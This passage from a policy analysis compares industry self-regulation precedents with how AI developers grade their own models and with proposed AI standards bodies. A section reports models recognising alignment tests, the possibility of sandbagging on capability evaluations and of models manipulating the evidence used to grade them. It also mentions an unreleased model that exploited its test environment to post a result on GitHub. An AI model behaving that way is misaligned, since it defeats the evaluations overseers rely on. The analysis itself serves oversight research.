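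The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still presents its figures without comparing them with those of similar non-members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

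### Does public authority do the real work?

Private schemes may be honest only when the government can punish cheating, and the details of their design may matter little. King and Lenox give a strong example from nuclear power, where the industry's safety institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, though, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks as well as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

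Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when firms keep their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to do so, even though they had the most to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

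Facilities were also more likely to keep their promises if they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. A firm that promises to police itself only to escape a penalty may do as little as possible afterwards. This suggests that regular inspections may be more useful than threatening firms into joining a scheme.

The law may also be needed to keep outside certifiers honest. Johnston argues in a Harvard Kennedy School working paper that private certification will not necessarily solve the problem of misleading company reports, because the certifier has to be credible too. One possible answer is legal liability for false statements, as in the government's cases against defence contractors and TRUSTe.

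But how private grading is organized can also matter a great deal, even when public authority stays the same. The same government stood behind the ratings of corporate bonds and mortgage securities, yet the grading differed greatly. In Gujarat, new audit rules made reports much more honest, although the same regulator could punish factories under both the old and new systems.

Factories in Gujarat accepted auditors they had not chosen because the regulator had the power to make them, so the result there does not show that the reforms would work without a regulator. Browser makers provide the best evidence that a private party can punish in a regulator's place.

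## How AI developers rate their own models

The largest AI developers set danger thresholds for their own models, test the models themselves and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Film studios and game publishers have less control over their grades, because an industry-wide board assigns them.

Governments have some influence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on the developers' voluntary policies. A government can also remove a model from the market. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. But a suspension on security grounds does not show whether the developer graded its model honestly.

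### The thresholds and who applies them

A danger threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four:

- Known weapons: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- New weapons: the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
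- Sabotage: people rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: the model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up.

For now, Anthropic applies the last threshold only to AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

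OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development too for a Critical one. AI can reach Critical in self-improvement by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 for several months, a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's doubling. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets its own levels for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, so "below the threshold" means something different at each company.

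Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet its Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic withheld the system from general release. But a developer that writes its own standard can leave a danger out of it, and its models then get no grade for that danger, lenient or strict.

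At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' risks. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

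### What a bad grade costs the developer

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, a bad grade could halt development and deployment. The company committed to pausing both if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It removed this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

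The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The timing looks bad, but the argument about competitors does not depend on it.

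Anthropic weakened its policy by removing the pause, but the change may have made honest grading easier. Herpfer and Maturana found that credit agencies were slower to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. A developer has a similar reason to hesitate if admitting a danger means stopping work. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic said that it had met its research threshold, though this one case cannot show whether it would have said the same under the old rules.

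If a model meets that threshold, Anthropic is now committed to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such models, it must also give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the trust's approval, and the reviewer must not have a financial interest in the company.

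Another of these commitments is to outperform paid outsiders at finding ways around the company's own safeguards. Anthropic set a similar goal for its defences against biological weapons, ran the comparison and marked the goal as complete in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Developers can also do more than their policies require. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model to improve security and alignment (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

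### High scores for ability and low scores for danger

A developer wants customers to believe that its models are highly capable, but it also wants regulators to believe they are safe. Both judgements can depend on the same skill. For example, a model that finds faults in software can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them.

These incentives could affect how hard a developer tries in each test. Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, takes effort, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its danger tests lacked these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A developer is less likely to make this mistake on a benchmark it plans to advertise.

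A developer can honestly report a high figure for its models' ability and a low one for their danger. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive with internal models. But in its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2.

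Anthropic's policy gives an example that helps explain the gap. In a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so algorithmic research must go three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the speed of research without more computing power for experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

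Cotra estimates this last figure at 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because discoveries get harder to find. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show that a large productivity gain does not prove the developer has understated the danger.

### The August report and the November reversal

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, among other things, and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

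*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

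METR read the private version and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), however, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

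The August grade was therefore probably not lenient, but Anthropic's public account was more confident than its private evidence supported. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date of the models under review. Under the revised policy, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic published the change and explained that such a trend might not lead to further acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when its own models were close to the threshold.

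On 5 November METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A score combining many benchmarks had been rising by 15 points a year and was now rising by 29.

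*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to go public, and it revised its account in successive securities filings. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that Anthropic had said the day before that its newest model, Claude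 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are consistent because one was about a single model and the other was about the company's overall progress.

It is hard to tell which way the pressure ran in these filings. Investors can sue a company that hides a known risk in its prospectus, which gives the company a reason to admit the danger. But some investors may see faster research as good news. Outsiders also cannot check the grade properly, because Anthropic has not said which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects from them.

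### Who controls the evidence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it received free use of the company's models. It therefore had no fee to lose by reporting unfavorable findings. But it needs developers' permission to see their internal data, and a developer that dislikes its findings could refuse next time.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's study of AI R&D acceleration at the company, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped an agreed check of how it allocated its computing power,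 according to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026).

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how it sped up its research could help competitors do the same. But outsiders have to trust the grader without seeing the evidence, much as they do with a private credit rating.

Other reviews had different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a shorter review in October, but it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

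An evaluator also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

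Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to an evaluator it works with. But if employees are unsure what they may tell METR, they will probably tell it less, and its interviews will be less useful.

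### Grades that developers did not commission

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies without being hired by them. Its Summer 2026 index covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores.

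Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

The reviewers relied mainly on public information, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims or easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing more, without making its models safer.

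The institute also has strong views of its own. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. In November the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

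The superintelligence indicator probably had little effect on the grades. It is one of ten indicators in one of the six areas, so if reviewers weighted indicators equally, moving from an F to an A+ on it would add only about 0.07 points (4.3/60) to a company's overall score, much less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. The institute's views affect the grades more through its choice of areas, which include existential safety, where even Anthropic received only a D+.

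AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI companies, universities and other organisations. AI companies can therefore help shape the standard used to grade their own models. The first version tested chatbots with prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, and graded them from Poor to Excellent by how often they gave unsafe answers. Most grades depended on how a chatbot compared with reference models, but Excellent required unsafe answers less than 0.1% of the time.

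AILuminate's grades depend less on judgement than the institute's, and another laboratory could repeat the tests. MLCommons also keeps some prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. But a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime may still be able to speed up AI research dangerously, and the benchmark was not designed to measure that.

### Models that suspect a test

As models improve, some of their abilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for skills used in AI research. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

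The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This makes good behaviour in these tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although the figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested or changed its behaviour.

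Comparing the model's behaviour with and without suspicion would be difficult. In 1,000 tests at this rate, only about 40 would be free of visible suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such tests could be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might also have had suspicions in those 40 that it did not express.

A model that suspects it is being tested might also deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less dangerous than it is. The developer's grade would then be too good even if its staff had followed every procedure honestly. It would be lenient only if they had ignored signs of the problem or skipped a required check. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

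Surprise inspections are less useful for AI models than they were for factories in Gujarat, because a model can change its behaviour as soon as something in a task looks artificial, faster than a factory can clean up its emissions when an inspector arrives.

Models may also help produce the evidence used to grade them. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of one of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind such assessments, developers must consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

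Records of ordinary use avoid part of the problem, because real work is less likely to look like a test. Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them, but an outside evaluator needs the company's permission to see those records.

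## Proposed AI standards bodies compared with the precedents

In 2026 several developers, officials and researchers proposed a shared standards body to test the most capable AI models, so that developers would no longer be the main judges of their own models. Most wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. By early December nobody had announced that an AI version had started work.

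### From Hassabis's essay to an industry body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body that would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as "frontier". Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of deception and of dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help to write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown. The industry would provide most of its funding.

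Hassabis wanted independent members to hold most of the board's seats and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers had reason to welcome a regular procedure. A month earlier, the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules.

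Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, noted that the regulator's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear. It is also unclear who would supervise the regulator, since Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official.

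The government's effort then stalled. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go any further, according to 李 (2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

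OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to create it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also run tests itself. 李 reports that they did not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers.

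The planned authority is much weaker than the body Hassabis described. His body could eventually have kept a failing model off the American market, whereas Stan notes that the companies' version has no defined enforcement powers. The planned authority may end up resembling the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already coordinates risk management. Every major developer except xAI belongs to the forum, but an April 2026 article in Lawfare points out that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

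### Other designs

The heads of the other two companies preferred different models over the summer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, like the one that regulates aviation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the government would control that threshold. The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its federal supervisor could write one instead.

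In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose using only non-industry money to fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while developers fund shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Each developer would commit both money and access to its models in a single multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

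In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes several specialised private evaluators instead of one large body. For example, an evaluator of cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and an evaluator of biological risks to the health department. Fathom, a non-profit, also favours competing private verifiers, which would need a licence.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how thorough an audit is, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. The levels would help readers tell whether a clean result came from a brief audit or a deep one, which a simple pass does not show. A separate body would oversee the auditors.

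| Design | Who pays | Who supervises | What happens to a failing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Mostly the industry | Federal government | Nothing at first, later no US release |
| Treasury-backed plan | Unclear | SEC, according to Bloomberg | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | No government body | Undecided |
| Thomas | Computing providers, through a levy | A new federal agency | Extra tests, fines or suspension |
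| Nguyen and colleagues | Non-industry money for standards, developers for shared tools | Left open | Left open |
| Cato Institute essay | Left open | Existing agencies, by type of risk | An agency decides whether to block it |

### FINRA's own record

FINRA mostly supervises how brokers behave and does not grade products, so it is an imperfect precedent for testing models. Its closest equivalent to a bad grade is a "restricted" label that warns investors about high-risk firms. It applied the label to no firms in the first year after it gained this power. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of brokers, and it had to apply the test for the label using public information, but FINRA's failure to label any firm still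 looks lenient.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect.

The government's role in securities self-regulation has also grown. According to Frazier's essay, an early SEC chairman hoped to keep the government's power like a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but never used. By 1975 the private regulators had left enough gaps that Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules. FINRA is therefore a precedent for self-regulation under a supervisor that can overrule it, and the three companies' plan copies only the self-regulation.

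### The argument from precedent

Supporters of a well-designed AI standards body can draw on the record of other industries with an argument in four steps:

1. Developers will press the body to grade leniently.
2. Visible errors, neutral assignment of graders, back-checks and a party able to exclude offenders have reduced leniency elsewhere.
3. AI standards bodies can have these features too.
4. The features would work soon enough to matter.

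If the first step is false, a simple industry body might be good enough. If any of the other steps is false, even a carefully designed body could produce lenient grades, or honest ones too late.

### Would developers press for leniency?

Companies that asked for the body may still put pressure on it. Thomas argues that developers would want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. One developer's accident could also damage the whole industry, as chemical companies found after Bhopal.

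But a company can support strict rules in general and still want a lenient grade for its own model. The film studios created their rating system and benefit from its reputation, yet their films seem to get more lenient ratings than similar independent films. A developer whose model fails a test a week before launch would have a strong reason to dispute the test, even if it sincerely supported the body in July.

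The companies could also be lenient with themselves and strict with outsiders. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the dominant American companies, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Large developers already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, and Axios reports that smaller companies would find such a process much harder. If the same three companies help to define what counts as a frontier model, write the tests and decide who must take them, they can shape the results without asking anyone to change a grade.

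The small number of developers makes the pressure worse. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, so each would provide about 0.03% of its membership income if all paid equally. If five AI developers split the cost of a body equally, each would provide 20%, twice the SEC's 10% limit for a credit rating agency's clients. Staying below that limit would take at least 11 members if they split the cost equally.

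Thomas's levy on computing providers is meant to dilute this influence, since the providers would pass the cost on to all their customers. The effect would be limited because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models. A fixed levy set by law would be safer than yearly contributions, since a company could not reduce it after a bad grade.

### How well the precedents transfer

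The best evidence for the second step comes from pollution audits and website certificates, where a checker can settle most disputes with a measurement or a list of authorised certificates. It is harder to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Gujarat experiment could not show which of its reforms mattered most. In the chemical industry, outside certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

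These objections are reasons to expect a smaller improvement, but there is still reason to expect some. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the factory could not replace them and somebody else might repeat their work. AI evaluators under the same conditions would have less to gain by pleasing a developer, even if their measurements were less exact. The improvement would probably be larger for narrow tests, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, than for an overall judgement that a model is safe.

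Reputation will probably do less to discourage lenient grading in AI than it did in other industries. Investors can check rating agencies' grades against decades of defaults, but the worst harms from AI might happen once and be impossible to reverse. Suppose 30 graded models are released and none causes a catastrophe. If the releases were independent and equally risky, the chance of a catastrophe per release could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A lenient grader could therefore keep a perfect record for years.

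Less serious incidents would provide more data. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its test environment to post a result on GitHub. If developers had to report every such incident, outsiders could see whether models with good grades caused fewer. The three companies' authority is supposed to write reporting standards, and these standards could be its most useful early contribution if the reports were public.

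### Can the safeguards be built for AI?

Back-checks would be easier than they were in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, while a factory's emissions may change between two visits. But there are few models, so one or two tests may decide the grade.

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model and a second team repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If five of the original results are false, the second team has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If the evaluator has falsified only the decisive result, the chance of repeating that test is 20%. The Gujarat back-checks covered the same share of readings, but each auditor worked at many factories and so had many chances to be caught. An AI body should therefore repeat every test that could change the grade, plus a random sample of the rest.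 This is probably feasible because there are so few models to test.

Assigning evaluators at random is less practical for now. Nguyen and colleagues state that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. If only two or three teams are qualified for a test, a random draw offers little protection, and a developer can get to know all of them. A neutral office could still choose the evaluator. Frazier's competing evaluators would need this safeguard most, because the vehicle tests in Chile suggest that customers who can choose among inspectors push pass rates up. Frazier recognises that developers may shop for a lenient evaluator and proposes a federal minimum standard, public performance measures and a requirement that evaluators audit one another.

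Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they grade. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and the standards body would compete with developers for the same people. Italian auditors who wanted the mayor to reappoint them had a reason to be lenient, and so do evaluators who want a job at a developer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would help, but it would make them harder to recruit. Thomas proposes licensing the developers' own safety officers and letting member companies lend staff to the committees that draft rules. This would bring in current knowledge but also increase the developers' influence over the standard.

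Gadinis prefers the precedent of the international board that writes accounting standards. The accounting profession founded the board's predecessor in 1973 and ran it as what Gadinis calls a club. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the board separated from the firms that funded it, and its members gave up their other jobs and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The separation made the standards more independent, but companies still choose their own auditors, who work for them. An AI body would need to make both its standards and the auditors independent of the companies being audited.

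Evaluators also need access to the model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they currently get it at the developer's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Their plan to tie funding to access by contract is sensible, because a developer could no longer keep funding a body while denying it access. But a company that expected a bad grade might refuse to sign, just as a film distributor can release a film without a rating. Only a law or a strong gatekeeper could prevent developers from opting out.

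Access before release would still come too late for some risks. Anthropic's research threshold concerns what a model does inside the company, where it may work for months before any customer sees it, but Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release. Thomas's proposal and the one by Nguyen and colleagues would both include models that developers use only internally, which seems necessary if the grade is meant to cover automated research.

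Secrecy is probably the hardest of these problems. A public log of website certificates exposes mistakes with little risk, but publishing a test that shows how a model helps to make a weapon could cause harm. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities.

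That would make a grade about as hard for the public to check as a private credit rating. Publishing everything about the grade that is safe to disclose would partly address this, including the exact model version, the standard, the amount of access, the evaluator's name and any disagreement from the second team. A cleared reviewer with no ties to the developer could then check the secret evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust that reviewer, but a developer would find it harder to misrepresent what the evaluation covered.

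### Who could keep a badly graded model out?

Four kinds of organisation might do for AI what browser makers do for website certificates.

Cloud providers could refuse to run uncertified models for customers. Thomas would ban them by law from offering foreign models that had not passed American tests. But a false grade would often do providers little harm, since they earn money when customers use the model. Some also own or invest in developers. Providers would have more reason to act if the law made them liable for hosting a model they knew had failed, or if models with good grades began attacking the providers' systems.

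Insurers that covered a developer or its customers would lose money directly if a wrongly graded model caused damage. They could demand better evidence or charge more for weak grades. However, they would not pay for losses above the policy limit. An insurer that covered $1 billion of a $100 billion disaster would pay only 1% of the total. Insurers could also exclude AI from their policies, which would protect them without making the models safer. They are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes.

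Government buyers have more at stake, because a badly graded model could expose secret information or fail during military work. Thomas suggests that the executive branch could require suppliers to meet the body's standards without waiting for a new law. But the Defense Department put off outside security assessments for its contractors because it feared losing suppliers, and frontier models have far fewer suppliers. The export-control order against Anthropic, however, showed that the government was willing to stop a leading developer. A requirement written in advance would be harder to waive for a favoured company, or to use against one that had annoyed the administration.

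App stores could remove consumer chatbots that lacked a valid grade, but this would have little effect on businesses that connect to a model directly, and none on a developer's internal use. Google runs one of the two main mobile stores and also develops models. The many missing loot box labels on its store suggest that a store owner will not check labels carefully when a false one does the owner little harm.

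A false grade most clearly harms government buyers and insurers, but neither can keep a model off the whole market. Cloud providers come closest to having that power, but they have the least reason to use it. A legal requirement that models pass before deployment would keep failing models off the market, but the three companies' plan does not include one.

### Whether it would work in time

Standards bodies have often taken decades to become independent or powerful. The accounting board took 28 years to separate from its funders. According to the Washington Examiner, Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, nearly half a century after it created the SEC. Gujarat took more than four years after the experiment ended to adopt random assignment. AI standards bodies may have less time. In July 2026 Hassabis warned that open-source models could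 have dangerous biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months.

A frightened industry can also set up a standards body quickly. The video game industry set up its ratings board within about a year of the first Senate hearings. AI developers could begin voluntary tests just as fast. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to protect developers from antitrust cases while they cooperate.

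Starting with voluntary tests is useful only if they later become compulsory. Hassabis would make them compulsory once they are "effective and robust", but a developer that funds the body and opposes compulsory testing could keep arguing that the tests need more work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a clear plan for making the system mandatory. A fixed date for an independent decision on whether to make the tests compulsory would be a better safeguard than a promise that formal rules "could quickly follow".

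Even if an AI standards body started quickly, models would still change after it graded them. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about once a quarter. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. They also think people should place only provisional confidence in early evaluations. Responsible Care's outside certifiers also checked procedures, with little visible benefit, so an AI body should keep testing the models too.

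The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument. The features could probably be in place for some tests within a year or two, but the precedents don't show that they would catch a rare and irreversible harm the first time.

### Self-regulation, public oversight and the Constitution

Supporters of an industry body now mostly defend it as the quickest option available. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest that the current administration will accept. Frazier's academic paper lists reasons to rely on private experts: governments know less about AI than developers do, and their procedures move too slowly (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). These are good reasons to let private experts write and run tests, but they do little to justify letting the graded firms supervise them.

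*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) also calls for workers and civil society to take part. The precedents mostly support Steele, because AI has no gatekeeper with both the power and the motives of the browser makers.

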